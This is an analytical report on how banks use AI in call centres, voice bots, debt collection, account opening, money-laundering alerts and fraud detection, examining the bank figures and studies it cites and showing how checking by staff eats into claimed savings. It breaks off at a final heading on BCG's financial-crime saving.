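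Bank call centres have to follow rules on financial advice that software helpdesks do not face. A handler can explain how an investment fund works, but may not be authorised to recommend it to a particular customer. A language model can produce a sentence that sounds helpful but amounts to a recommendation. A bank can limit the assistant to approved wording, but this makes it less useful for unusual questions.

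A shorter call can be worse service for distressed customers. Handlers at the pension company took calls about deaths, unemployment and losing the ability to work. Calls about unemployment averaged 898 seconds, compared with 487 for calls about pensions already being paid. A bank that rewards handlers for shorter calls may push them to hurry the customers who most need time.

Fraud calls may be the hardest case. Taobao customers gave less detail when handlers used the assistant, and more often just agreed with what the handler wrote. That is convenient for a complaint about a late parcel, but a customer coached by a fraudster may also just agree, when the bank needs her to explain in her own words who asked her to make the payment. Still, an assistant that quickly finds the right procedure could help the bank stop a payment before the money leaves.

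### What banks report

Banks publish figures on speed more readily than figures on whether problems were solved. That fits how they run call centres. According to Deloitte's *AI-assisted customer service in banks*, they often judge them by a few measures, such as handle time, cost per contact and satisfaction scores.

Bank of America says that more than 18,000 call handlers use EricaAssist, which summarises why the customer is calling and recommends next steps. It says the tool cuts the average call by nearly one minute, but does not report the previous average length, the period measured or any control group. Without the previous length, readers cannot tell whether a minute is 20% of a five-minute call or 10% of a ten-minute one. The bank published the figure when it announced new generative AI features, and did not separate their effect from that of the existing tool. An earlier Bank of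 America announcement, *AI Adoption by BofA’s Global Workforce Improves Productivity, Client Service* (2025), had already credited AI with shorter calls.

In Britain, NatWest's *Being a trusted partner for tomorrow’s banking through technology* credits AI with saving more than 70,000 hours in retail banking, through automatic call summaries and simpler replies to complaints. The bank does not explain how it measured the hours or how many came from each use. If the bank saved them all in one year, they would equal the work of about 40 full-time employees, out of around 60,000.

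OCBC's published results are harder to interpret. In 2023, the bank was testing Whisper, a tool that transcribes and summarises calls as they happen. In *GenAI helps OCBC provide real-time resolutions to issues*, the technology journalist Grace Chng (2024) reported that generative AI had improved the bank's net promoter score by 20% to 30%. This score is the percentage of customers who would recommend a service minus the percentage who would not. A 20% improvement could mean a rise from 10 to 12 or from 50 to 60.

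*AI simplifies OCBC employees’ customer service tasks, increases productivity* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a manager at OCBC's service centre who saves around 20 hours a month because AI detects problems in customer feedback and sends them to the right department sooner. The article also reports that calls have fallen to one-fifth of their previous level, but does not specify the period or whether the figure covers the whole centre or only her team. An 80% fall would be far larger than any effect in the controlled studies, and changes to the app or a chatbot could also have contributed.

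Even so, finding problems early, such as the confusing shop name, could reduce repeat contacts in a way that faster answers cannot. OCBC's dashboards track the reasons for calls, waiting times, complaints and repeated requests, according to MEED's *OCBC sharpens service delivery with AI, digital and data*. The bank could use these data to compare repeat contacts about problems that AI helped it find with repeat contacts about similar problems found without AI.

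### Monitoring, harder calls and learning

The transcripts that an assistant needs also let managers examine every call. At the pension company, handlers and trainers welcomed this, because judging someone on three calls had often given an unfair picture of their work. The trainers, who were former handlers, decided which results to share and used them for coaching. Handlers might react very differently if a bank used the same data to rank or discipline them.

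Faster work can also lead to higher targets. Managers at the software company estimated that bonuses made up 20% to 40% of a typical handler's pay. They told Brynjolfsson and colleagues that employers commonly raise targets when too many people meet them. Handlers could then lose the extra pay but still have to work at the faster pace.

The assistant also made the job more pleasant. Customers wrote more politely, and requests to speak to a manager fell by almost 25%, from about 6% of chats. Handlers with less than six months' experience were less likely to leave, but the company may have given the assistant to people it expected to stay.

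When chatbots answer the simple questions, the calls left for staff may be harder on average. Suppose a bank receives 50 easy calls of four minutes and 50 difficult ones of twelve, an average of eight minutes. A chatbot takes 40 of the easy calls, and an AI assistant makes the other 60 calls 10% shorter. The average handle time for staff still rises to 9.6 minutes. A manager who looks only at the average could conclude that staff had become slower, even though they handle both types of call faster and get fewer easy calls between the difficult ones.

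Handlers can also learn from an assistant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues examined periods when software failures cut off the suggestions. Handlers who had used the assistant for several months still finished chats faster than they had before getting it. This improvement appeared among those who had followed its suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had often ignored them. Outages were rare, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

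New bank staff may have fewer chances to learn in this way if a chatbot takes the simple calls they would otherwise practise on. Later versions of the assistant could also have fewer new solutions to learn from if the best handlers stop working out their own answers. Developers train the assistant on these handlers' conversations, but at the software company the handlers increasingly followed its suggestions, even though the quality of their chats fell slightly.

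## Voice bots and chatbots that answer customers alone

A voice bot or chatbot that deals with customers alone can save the whole cost of the handler, whereas an AI assistant for call handlers only shortens calls. But no human checks the bot's answers before customers get them. The bank's savings depend mostly on how many problems the bot actually solves, a number banks rarely publish.

### A call with no human on the line

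Suppose the customer with the unrecognised £60 charge reaches a voice bot. Like an assistant, the bot must first recognise her speech, but it must also judge when she has finished speaking. It may interrupt her while she is looking for the date of the payment if it replies too early, and she may think the line has gone dead if it waits too long.

Next, the bot has to check who she is. It can tell anyone when a branch opens, but it needs proof of identity before it mentions a transaction, and stronger proof before it changes anything. The bank may match her phone number to its records, ask for part of a passcode or send a request to her banking app. A customer whose phone has just been stolen can't approve a request in the app, so some of the most urgent fraud calls will need a human.

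The bot then identifies why she is ringing. Older phone menus made customers press a number, and many chatbots matched each sentence to a purpose on a fixed list. A bot that uses a language model can generate a follow-up question, such as whether she bought anything from a shop that trades under another name. If she did, that may solve the problem within a minute.

If she didn't, the bot has to block the card and open a dispute, which it can do only with access to the right systems. Wells Fargo uses AI agents for balance enquiries and replacement debit cards, according to PYMNTS's *KeyBank Taps $100 Million Increase in Technology Spend*. Both are common requests with clear rules. Neither the bot nor a call handler can decide on a refund. But the bot can give her a false answer without anyone at the bank hearing it, and the bank may be legally liable for that answer.

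Finally, the bot may have to hand the call to a human. If it passes on the customer's confirmed identity and a summary of the problem, the handler saves a few minutes. But Deloitte describes customers who prove who they are, explain the problem, get transferred and have to explain it all again. The bank then pays for both the bot and the full human call, and the customer is more annoyed than if a person had answered at once.

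### Contained does not mean solved

The usual measure of a bot's success is its containment rate, the share of contacts that end without a transfer to a human. Phone systems record this automatically because they log every transfer, but they don't log why a customer hung up.

The customer with the £60 charge counts as contained if the bot solves her problem. She also counts if she gives up after the bot misunderstands her three times, believes a wrong answer, or hangs up and goes to a branch. A bank could raise its containment rate by making the option to speak to a person harder to find.

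Counting repeat contacts corrects part of this. The bank can check whether a contained customer comes back about the same problem within about two weeks, by any route, including chat, a branch or a formal complaint. But this check misses the customer who decides that £60 isn't worth another hour on the phone. The contact centre spends nothing more on her, so the bot appears to have saved money even though she is still £60 out of pocket.

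To catch more of these cases, the bank could send a random 5% of callers straight to a human and let the rest start with the bot. It could then compare how often each group opens and wins disputes. If the bot group opens far fewer disputes about similar charges, some of those customers have probably given up.

### KeyBank's 25 cents and nine dollars

Christopher Gorman, chief executive of KeyCorp, the parent of the American bank KeyBank, said on its January 2026 results call that a call costs $0.25 using AI and $9 if a human picks it up (KeyCorp, 2026). EMARKETER's *Banks highlight savings from AI in latest earnings* put the cost of an AI call at about 35 cents and reported that AI had cut KeyBank's call-centre costs by 97%. A fall from $9 to 25 cents is 97%, and a fall to 35 cents is 96%, but both percentages compare the cost of a single AI call with that of a single human call. Total call-centre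 costs would fall that far only if the bot answered every call and solved every problem.

A more realistic estimate starts from the fact that the bank pays for the bot on every call, and pays for a human as well whenever the bot fails:

expected cost per call = bot cost + human cost × (share handed over + share contained that comes back)

Suppose a bot call costs 35 cents, the higher estimate, and the bot handles 40% of calls without a human, but a fifth of those customers come back and reach one. Human agents then take the 60% of calls that the bot hands over, plus another 8% from customers who return. The expected cost is $0.35 + $9 × (0.60 + 0.08), or $6.47, which is 28% less than the $9 cost of a human call. With a bot cost of 25 cents the saving would be 29%, so the disagreement over the price of an AI call hardly matters.

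The saving depends on how many customers the bot handles without an agent and how many of them contact the bank again. The table shows the saving at different rates of each, using the same costs. These figures are also illustrative, because KeyBank has not published either rate.

| Share of calls contained | Nobody returns | A fifth return | Half return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 36% | 28% | 16% |
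| 60% | 56% | 44% | 26% |
| 80% | 76% | 60% | 36% |

A bot that contains 80% of calls but leaves half of those customers to ring again saves no more than one that contains 40% and solves the problem every time. The first bot would look twice as good if the bank compared only containment rates.

The formula also shows why a bank may keep a mediocre bot. At 35 cents a call, the bot pays for itself if it saves human agents from having to take one call in 26. The other 25 customers have to go through the bot before they reach a person, but the bank's costs don't include their time.

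Even these estimates probably overstate the savings, because the formula assumes that every call costs the same for a human to answer, while bots mostly solve the short, simple ones. If the 32% of calls that the bot solves in the first example would have cost $5 each for a human to answer, not $9, the saving falls from 28% to 14%. Part of the $9 may also cover supervisors, buildings and software, which the bank still has to pay for when a bot solves a call.

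KeyBank's results for its whole contact centre are much closer to these figures than to 97%. The bank moved the centre to cloud software between May 2023 and October 2024 and added new AI tools. According to American Banker's *KeyBank lowers costs by moving contact center to the cloud*, calls to staff fell by 15%, online chats with staff rose by 50%, and the centre's total running costs fell by about 10%. Some customers evidently switched from phone to chat and still needed a person. If staff had previously handled 20 chats for every 100 calls, their total contacts would have fallen by only 4%. The 10% also includes whatever the bank saved by retiring its old equipment, so AI's share is smaller.

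Gorman played down the comparison, calling such examples "small, very focused things" and telling analysts that it was too early to claim many efficiencies from AI. KeyCorp was meanwhile raising its annual spending on technology and operations from $900 million to $1 billion.

### Shorter queues, longer hours and more languages

Bots have advantages besides cost. A bot can answer thousands of customers at once, so nobody waits, and it works at night, when a customer abroad may find that her card has stopped working. A language model can also hold a conversation in many languages, including ones for which a bank could not staff a night shift. The bank would still have to test each language separately, because speech recognition tends to work less well for languages and accents that were rare in its training data.

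Customers who need a human can benefit too, because they wait less when a bot takes some of the calls. Suppose 20 handlers take calls that average eight minutes and keep them busy 95% of the time. A standard queueing formula, which assumes that calls arrive at random and nobody hangs up, gives an average wait of about six minutes. If a bot takes 3% of the calls, the wait almost halves, and if it takes 10%, the wait drops to just over a minute. The wait falls this steeply because handlers who are almost always busy have little spare time to clear the queue after a busy spell.

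Commonwealth Bank (2024), Australia's largest bank, credited AI-powered messaging in its app with helping to reduce call-centre waiting times by 40% in a year. The bank did not separate AI's effect from that of other changes, but a reduction of this size is plausible, since a much smaller percentage fall in calls could produce it.

However, a bank can't use the same drop in calls both to shorten waits and to cut staff. If the bot in the example removes 10% of the calls and the bank then cuts two of the 20 handlers, the average wait goes back up to nearly seven minutes.

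Banks publish much more about how widely customers use their bots than about what the bots solve. KakaoBank in South Korea uses a language model as a main point of contact for enquiries in its app, and Lloyds in Britain uses a system called Athena to answer common questions from customers and staff. PYMNTS describes both systems but does not report what share of problems either one solves. The best-known American example is Bank of America's Erica, which has dealt with customers directly since 2018, unlike EricaAssist, the bank's tool for call handlers. A speaker in an American Banker discussion measured Erica's progress by the number of interactions. A customer who rephrases the same question four times can add several interactions to that count without getting an answer.

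Customers may also contact the bank more often when it is easier to do so. People who would never wait 20 minutes to ask about a small fee may ask a bot. If contacts rose by 30% in the $6.47 example, the bank's total saving would fall from 28% to less than 7%, although more customers would get an answer.

Customers have also begun to use AI to make calls for them. PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026) describes a service that rings businesses for paying subscribers, negotiates their bills and books appointments. A bank that receives such a call has to identify the customer and confirm that they authorised it. Long queues may also stop discouraging calls, because customers no longer have to wait on hold themselves.

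### The 45 jobs at Commonwealth Bank

In June 2025, Commonwealth Bank put a voice bot on its main line for customer enquiries. iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles* reported that the bot identified what callers wanted and, where necessary, passed them to a suitable specialist. The bank's spokesperson said automating simple queries let its teams focus on complex ones.

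In July the bank announced that it no longer needed 45 customer service roles, just under 2% of its contact-centre staff of about 2,400. They were among 90 jobs due to go, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA axes jobs for AI and offshoring*, which also listed staff who answered customers in the bank's online chat.

The bank justified the cut by claiming the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots* reported this figure and the union's denial. Union members who worked on the phones said calls were rising, and that managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer calls. When the bank would not disclose its call volumes, the union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

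The bank reversed its decision in August, before a hearing due on the 25th. A spokesperson told Information Age that the bank's assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. The bank apologised to the employees and said it would review its internal processes. The employees could keep their jobs, move to another role in the bank or leave with a redundancy payment.

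The bank's public statement did not mention call volumes. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* reported a more specific admission, that management had failed to properly consider that an increase in calls would continue for some months. The Market Online went further and presented the rise in calls as the opposite of what the bot was meant to do.

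The bank's claim and the union's could both have been true. If weekly calls had risen from 50,000 to 55,000 in a month and the bot had dealt with 2,000 of them, staff would still have had 53,000 to answer. (These weekly totals are invented.) Staff would have had fewer calls than without the bot, but more than the month before. The number of staff a bank needs depends on how many calls they have to answer, not on how many the bot handles.

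The claimed reduction also looks small for 45 jobs. At eight minutes each, 2,000 calls take 267 hours, about what seven full-time employees work in a week. If handlers spend only 60% of their paid time on calls, the work would take 12 employees, still far fewer than 45. The bank has not published its calculation. The calls may have been longer, some of the jobs may have been part-time, or the bank may have had other reasons for the cut.

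The case is therefore good evidence that the bank planned its staffing badly, but weak evidence of how well the bot worked. Neither side published the bot's containment rate or the number of repeat contacts. Calls may have risen for reasons unrelated to the bot, and the dispute ended without a ruling on the evidence. Waiting longer would have cost the bank little. It had about 220 open frontline roles in its retail division at the time, so it could have watched call volumes for a few months and then moved people into vacancies as the need for handlers fell.

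The reversal did not slow the bank's use of AI or end its job cuts. In early 2026 it cut about 300 jobs, most of them in technology, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA cuts 300 jobs following $5 billion profit*. The bank also announced a Future Workforce programme, and the union wants it to use the programme to support displaced staff. Later in the year, iTnews' *CBA to cut 176 technology and engineering roles* reported that the bank was making further cuts and denied that the work was going overseas. The bank was also preparing to extend its use of an AI agent, which coordinates other software, beyond its retail bank.

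The bank has changed how it plans for such cuts, or at least how it describes the planning. Neely (2026), in *Commonwealth Bank has mapped every task*, reports that the bank has divided every role into tasks, listed the skills each task needs, and begun showing employees which other roles they could move into. It is spending roughly A$90 million over three years, and more than 34,000 employees use its AI-powered career platform. In 2025, a task map would have shown which of the handlers' tasks the bot could do, but not how many customers were about to ring. In November 2026, members of parliament questioned the heads of Australia's four largest banks about AI and offshore job cuts, according to The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026).

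### AI callers that ask for money

The strongest experimental evidence on AI and human callers in lending comes from debt collection, where the lender calls the customer. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied a large Chinese online lender that used both AI and human callers to reach people who had missed a payment. The AI it used in 2021 and 2022 spoke in an obviously synthetic voice. It confirmed the borrower's name, stated the debt, sorted the reply into one of seven categories and gave a scripted response. It then warned of late fees and a damaged credit record.

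The lender ran a randomised experiment on borrowers who had fallen behind for the second time. Human callers rang half of them from day two after the missed payment. The AI rang the other half from day two to day five, and humans took over on day six. By day five the AI had collected 24% less than the human callers, a gap equal to 12% of the money overdue.

Very small debts provided a natural experiment. The lender left almost all debts with 300 yuan (about $42) or less of outstanding principal to the AI permanently, while humans took over slightly larger ones by day six. Choi and colleagues compared debts just above and just below the limit. The table shows how much less the lender had collected where it used AI, as a percentage of the amount originally overdue.

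| Days after the missed payment | AI on days 2 to 5, then humans | AI permanently (small debts) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 4% |
| 30 | 0.8% | 9% |
| 360 | 0.7% | 5% |

The small-debt comparison understates the gap in the first few days, because the AI also made about 80% of the early calls on debts just above the limit. In the randomised experiment, humans closed most of the gap soon after taking over, but a small part remained a year later. Borrowers whom the AI had called first were also more likely to miss later payments. For the next payment due, their miss rate was 2.3 percentage points higher than the human group's 60%.

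Borrowers whose first call came from a human at a weekend, or from an inexperienced human caller, initially paid less but soon caught up, unlike those the AI called first. Choi and colleagues take this as a sign that contact by AI itself has an effect. But they add that even the inexperienced humans collected much more than the AI, so an equally ineffective human might have done the same lasting harm.

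Promises seem to explain part of the difference. In the first conversation, borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise the AI that they would pay. Those who did promise were 20 points less likely to pay that day than those who had promised a human. Human and AI callers recorded promises slightly differently, but the AI also got fewer same-day payments overall. Borrowers were no quicker to hang up on the AI in the first ten seconds, so dislike of machines alone does not explain the difference. Human callers also rang more often, but the shorter gaps between their calls accounted for less than a fifth of their first-day advantage.

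Until April 2022, humans were much more likely than the AI to ring a borrower's "emergency contacts", typically parents or colleagues. This gave them an advantage, but a bank should not want to copy it. After the lender stopped such calls in the first days, humans' lead over the AI narrowed from 13 to 9 percentage points. Higher collections are a success for the lender, but the borrower may see them differently.

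The AI's lower cost made up some of the shortfall. After Choi and colleagues deducted the callers' pay, the AI was roughly as profitable as human callers on small debts in the long run, but slightly less profitable when they weighted debts by size. They left out the costs of recruiting, training and managing callers, and of developing the software. The most successful upgrade to the AI raised collections in the first five days by 8%, but the human callers who took over on day six were left with harder cases and collected less. Choi and colleagues found no reliable increase in the total.

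These results don't carry over directly to someone who rings her bank about a £60 charge, because she wants the conversation to succeed, while a borrower in arrears may want it to end. Choi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Luo and co-authors (2019), in which AI callers offered borrowers an attractive loan renewal and sold as many as proficient human staff did. When the AI said at the start that it was a machine, its success rate fell by 80%. A customer's willingness to cooperate therefore seems to depend on the request and on whether she knows she is talking to a machine.

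Language models can now respond to a borrower's circumstances instead of picking a script, and synthetic voices can pass for human. But in the simulated negotiations of *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (2025), the models conceded too much compared with human negotiators. A bot that grants every request for more time could cost a bank as much as one that borrowers ignore. To address this, the researchers added separate modules to plan the negotiation and judge the decisions.

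A more natural voice may not get borrowers to keep their promises either. Choi and colleagues suggest that once people cannot tell AI callers from human ones, they may assume that every caller is an AI. Borrowers would then feel less bound by a promise to any caller, including the bank's human staff.

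## Processing documents, payments and alerts in the back office

In the back office, no customer is waiting on the phone, so a person can check the AI's work before it takes effect. But checking can take up most of the time the AI saves. If a bank checks less, it saves more time but misses more errors.

Even a small percentage saving is valuable at a large bank. According to Bank of America's *Enterprise Platforms* (2025), a presentation to investors, the bank's operations division employs 34,000 people and costs $4.8 billion a year, so cutting that cost by 1% would save $48 million a year.

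### Opening a business account

Suppose two partners who run a café apply for a business account. One owns 60% of the company directly. The other owns 70% of a holding company, which owns the remaining 40%. Before opening the account, the bank has to establish who the partners are, who ultimately owns the business and whether it is allowed to deal with them.

A company's application to a bank may include a certificate of incorporation, a list of shareholders, two passports and a lease. Older software could read printed characters and copy them from fixed positions on a familiar form, and staff typed in the rest. A language model can find the company number or a shareholder's name wherever it appears on the page. An employee still has to work out any value that the model could not read or that differs between documents.

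Small error rates add up across a file. Bank of America reports that its document system classifies data with more than 97% accuracy. If a model extracted each of 20 details from a file with 97% accuracy, and its errors were independent, only 54% of files would contain no errors.

Older software already does much of the identity check. It compares the passport photo with a new picture of the applicant and checks the passport details against official databases. An AI agent can also compare the application with every other document in the file. The consultancy BCG's presentation *How AI-First Banks Are Rewriting the Rules of Retail Banking* (2026) describes an agent that flags mismatches, missing documents and duplicates. If a passport looks forged, a person should decide what to do.

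Working out who owns the café takes more reading. Banks commonly have to identify anyone who ultimately owns more than 25% of a company. The second partner owns 70% of the holding company, which owns 40% of the café, so his share is 0.40 × 0.70, or 28%, and the bank must check him too. A conventional program can do this multiplication, but only after somebody has entered the chain of ownership. An agent can fetch the holding company's filings, read the list of shareholders and continue up the chain if one of them is another company. If it misreads 70% as 10%, the partner's share appears to be 4% and the bank would not check him. The finished file would still look complete, so an employee needs to compare the ownership chart with the filings before approving it.

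The bank also checks the owners' names against lists of people under sanctions and of politicians and other public officials, known as politically exposed persons, whose accounts carry a higher risk of corruption. Older programs flag similar spellings, so a customer with a common name can produce dozens of matches. A language model can compare dates of birth, nationalities and news reports, and explain why a match is probably a different person. Staff still have to check the doubtful matches. In Britain and the EU, a senior manager must approve an account for a politically exposed person.

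Many applications are missing something, such as a page of the lease. Previously the file waited in a queue until an employee noticed and wrote to the customer. An AI agent can request the missing item, check the reply and pass any remaining problem to a person with a summary. In BCG's design, files unsuitable for automation go directly to staff, for example when the client has not given consent. After a person has approved the application, an ordinary program can open the account without a language model.

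BCG reports that AI has cut turnaround time in bank operations by 70%. Turnaround time is how long customers wait, and it can fall even if staff work just as long. Suppose the café's application takes ten days, including two hours of staff work. An AI agent that asks for missing documents overnight could shorten the wait to three days while staff still spend almost two hours on the file. The café would get its account sooner and the bank would be less likely to lose the customer to a competitor, but staff would save little time.

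### Investigating a money-laundering alert

A year later, the café deposits £9,000 in cash over three days, four times its usual amount, and the bank's monitoring system raises an alert. Older systems use fixed rules, such as a limit on how far cash deposits may exceed a customer's average. Many banks have added predictive models that rank the alerts by risk, but people still choose the rules and thresholds. A language model adds little at this step because the data are mostly numbers and the volumes are very large. Bank of America, for example, monitors about 72.6 million clients a day.

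An investigator then gathers evidence from the account history, the ownership file, earlier alerts and public records. Older scripts could collect a fixed set of these, but an agent can choose what to look up next. If it finds that there was a street festival that weekend, it can check whether the café's card payments rose too. A rise in both cash and card payments would fit a busy weekend, while a rise in cash alone would be more suspicious. The investigator has to check what the agent left out as well as what it found.

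Next, someone has to write an account of the case. Older software could fill a template with names, dates and amounts. A language model can draft the whole narrative, which is probably its largest contribution to this process. But the model may write that the festival explains the deposits when the record shows only that both happened on the same weekend. Links from each statement to its source help the investigator tell evidence from guesswork before she signs.

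Finally, the bank closes the case or reports it. In Britain, an investigator who suspects money laundering refers the case to a nominated officer, who decides whether to report it to the National Crime Agency. Older systems could close alerts that met fixed conditions, and an agent can recommend closing a case and give reasons. A person still decides whether to report, and a person also needs to approve closures, or at least a sample of them, because a wrongly closed case may never come up again.

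Banks must also avoid tipping off the customer about a report. An agent that is useful for requesting documents from new applicants could tip off the café's owners by asking them why the bank suspected them. The bank can prevent this by giving the agent that works on alerts no means of contacting customers.

Some banks have begun to use AI agents for this work. BNY, which holds and services investors' assets, has given agents their own logins and human managers, and calls them "digital employees". They validate payment instructions, among other tasks. Goldman Sachs has worked with the AI company Anthropic on agents for trade accounting and for vetting new clients. Payments and trades are easier to check than judgements about suspicious activity, because staff or another program can compare the agent's result with the client's instruction or the other party's record.

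### How checking uses up the saving

The time that AI saves on a case depends on how much checking and repair it creates:

net time saved = old time − (AI run time + review time + error rate × repair time)

The time an AI system runs counts as staff time only if an employee has to wait for it or operate it. An agent that works overnight adds to the computing bill but takes no staff time. The time the task took before AI should include fixing human errors, since employees also mistype numbers.

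Suppose an employee takes 60 minutes to prepare an account-opening file by hand. With AI, she spends 2 minutes submitting the documents and collecting the result, and one file in twenty contains an error. Checking a file against all its original documents takes 45 minutes, and correcting an error found that way takes another 40. If she checks every file, she saves an average of 60 − (2 + 45 + 0.05 × 40) = 11 minutes per file.

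The bank could instead check a random tenth of the files. The average review time falls to 4.5 minutes per file, but nine in ten errors are missed. Each of these might take 120 minutes to correct later, which raises the average repair time to 112 minutes per error. Even so, the saving is 60 − (2 + 4.5 + 0.05 × 112), or about 48 minutes per file.

A third option is to check the files most likely to be wrong, such as those with poor scans or conflicting values. The last row of the table assumes that a fifth of the files contain four-fifths of the errors and that the bank can identify those files.

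| Files checked | Review per file | Repair per file | Time saved per file | Errors missed per 1,000 files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 45 min | 2 min | 11 min | 0 |
| Random 10% | 4.5 min | 5.6 min | 48 min | 45 |
| Riskiest 20% | 9 min | 2.8 min | 46 min | 10 |

Checking the riskiest files saves almost as much time as checking the random sample and misses far fewer errors. The bank would still need to check a small random sample to find out whether the files it considers safe really are.

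These numbers are invented, and they assume that reviewers notice every error in the files they check. A reviewer who has found nothing wrong in the last 19 files may only skim the twentieth. Her review time would fall and the saving would appear to grow, but she would miss more errors.

The best choice also depends on what a missed error costs. In this example, full review is cheaper than the random sample if a missed error costs the bank more than about 16 hours of work, or the equivalent in compensation and fines. A wrong postcode costs much less than that, but an account for a sanctioned company could cost far more. A bank can therefore sample the addresses and have a person check every possible sanctions match.

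### When fewer alerts mean worse detection

A bank can also save investigators' time by raising fewer alerts, since most are false positives, where the customer has done nothing wrong. But a system can also raise fewer alerts because it misses more criminals.

Suppose 100 of a bank's 100,000 customers are laundering money. The table compares the bank's old monitoring system with two possible replacements that each halve the number of alerts.

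| System | Alerts | Launderers caught | Launderers missed | Alerts that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 2,000 | 60 | 40 | 3% |
| Replacement A | 1,000 | 70 | 30 | 7% |
| Replacement B | 1,000 | 40 | 60 | 4% |

If each alert takes two hours to investigate, each replacement saves 2,000 hours. Both also raise the share of alerts that are genuine. But replacement B misses 20 more launderers than the old system, and a bank that reported only hours saved and false positives would present it as a success.

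A bank cannot tell from its own records how many money launderers it has missed. Victims of card fraud usually complain, so the bank eventually learns of many frauds it missed. With money laundering, no victim calls the bank, and the authorities seldom tell it what came of the reports it files.

Checking random customers would not help much either. With replacement B, 60 launderers remain among 99,000 customers without an alert, so a random sample of 1,000 would on average contain fewer than one of them. Running the old and new systems side by side for several months and investigating the alerts from both would be more informative. Investigators would then find at least 20 launderers whom the old system had flagged and replacement B had not, but they would still not learn about launderers whom both systems had missed.

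If AI halves the time it takes to investigate an alert, the bank can either employ fewer investigators or investigate more alerts. Investigating more alerts might catch more money launderers without reducing staff hours, so a count of hours saved would show no benefit.

### Labour saved at JPMorganChase, Bank of America and Axis Bank

JPMorgan Chase has published one of the few figures that relate back-office output to staff numbers. Its *Form 8-K* (2026), which contains the slides for its 23 February investor meeting, reports that accounts per full-time operations employee in the consumer bank rose by 6% in 2025. The bank had no control group for this comparison.

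The slide attributes only one of its productivity figures, the one for coding, to AI. Jeremy Barnum, the chief financial officer, used the 6% as an example of productivity gains in general. He said that no single initiative was likely to be material for a company of that size, according to JPMorganChase's transcript. AI may have contributed to the 6%, but so may better conventional software, simpler products or customers doing more for themselves in the app.

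The ratio can also rise because the bank has more accounts. Its consumer bank served 3% more customers in 2025. If accounts grew at the same rate, having about 3% fewer operations staff would be enough to produce the 6% rise. Company-wide operations headcount fell by 4%. An account is also an imperfect measure of work, because a new, unused savings account counts as much as a business account with daily payments and a monthly dispute.

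The consumer bank expects much faster progress. Marianne Lake, its chief executive, wrote in JPMorganChase's *Consumer & Community Banking* (2026) that operations aimed for "more than 40% gross productivity efficiency by 2030" and were on track to do better. She did not define the term. The bank needs gains of 7% a year, not far above what it achieved in 2025, if she meant 40% more accounts per employee over five years, and almost 11% a year if she meant 40% less labour per account.

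Bank of America reports that its generative AI system, built in-house and already in use, processes death certificates ten times faster. It also projects that the system will halve the time spent on invoices and statements in its private bank. The bank does not say in its presentation whether the time for death certificates includes human review, which matters because a mistake could freeze a living customer's account.

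The effect on the whole department depends on how much staff time such documents take. If death certificates took up 0.1% of the working time of Bank of America's 34,000 operations staff, cutting that time by 90% would free the equivalent of about 31 full-time jobs. The same system could save far more time if the bank extended it to other documents, since the bank receives about 3 billion records a year.

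In Retail Banker International, an analyst at the data company GlobalData reports that AI partly generates 65% of loan approval letters at Axis Bank in India and that AI systems have processed more than 115 million document tasks there. These figures measure how much the bank uses AI. A letter counts towards the 65% whether AI wrote one sentence or nearly all of it. The analyst links the figures to higher output per employee and to 3,000 job cuts in 2025, but gives no processing times from before and after the bank introduced AI.

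Tearsheet's *Even the largest bank doesn't get a break when dealing with fraud* links to a 2025 analysis that found nearly 70% of banks' AI uses had no reported outcome or measurable return. One reason it gives is that banks struggle to separate the effect of generative AI from their overall growth.

### Losses avoided through fraud detection

Preventing fraud saves a bank money without necessarily saving any labour. If a model stops a £10,000 theft, the bank or its customer keeps the money, but the bank's staff don't have any less work to do. The bank may even need more people to check the payments it has stopped. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan’s Dimon Positions AI as Competitive Banking Battleground* quotes Jamie Dimon making a similar distinction between technology projects that raise revenue, those that avoid costs and those that address risk and fraud.

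According to JPMorgan Chase's slides, the consumer bank's unit cost of fraud fell 11% in 2025. This cost is the bank's fraud losses plus its direct expense of dealing with fraud, measured in cents per $100 of sales. The 11% fall therefore combines losses avoided with any labour saved, and the slides do not give separate figures.

The total cost of fraud may have fallen by less than the unit cost, because the consumer bank's payments volume grew by 9% in 2025. If sales volume grew at the same rate, the total fell by only about 3% (0.89 × 1.09 ≈ 0.97). Keeping fraud from growing along with payments is still an achievement, and the unit cost is the better measure of how well the bank controls fraud.

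Lake also reported a 21% fall in the rate of fraud and scam claims across payment methods. She attributed it to the bank's "ongoing efforts", which included new ways to log in, blocks on risky payments that began on social media, and better models for detecting suspicious logins. The bank did not estimate how much of the fall came from AI.

Bank of America's best-known figure is a 55% reduction in fraud losses. Its technology chief, Hari Gopalkrishnan, attributed this to AI models at an investor day in November 2025, according to National Mortgage News. Holly O'Neill, who runs consumer banking, said at the same event that AI-enabled processes had helped to halve fraud losses since 2018, Banking Dive reported. Her account gives AI only part of the credit for about seven years of improvement. In another article, Banking Dive described the halving as a fall in the fraud loss rate. If the rate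 halved while payments grew by 50%, total losses would have fallen by only a quarter.

A 55% reduction over seven years works out at about 11% a year. That matches JPMorganChase's figure for 2025, although the two banks measure different things.

These savings come mostly from older technology. Teresa Heitsenrether, JPMorganChase's data chief, said the bank could quantify AI's value very well, but that most of it came from traditional machine learning in areas such as fraud and card marketing. Barnum likewise said machine learning had been improving fraud detection for many years. Bank of America uses more than 50 AI fraud models. These results are good evidence for predictive AI in banking, but they don't show what language models or agents will achieve in the back office.

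Fraud losses also don't measure false alarms, which would rise if a bank cut its losses by blocking every unusual payment. Heitsenrether said the bank's models had become better at telling risky payments from unusual but legitimate ones. A bank could show this by publishing the share of genuine payments it blocks alongside its fraud losses. It would also need to say whether it had changed its refund rules, because its own losses fall if it refunds fewer victims.

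### BCG's 50% saving on financial crime work

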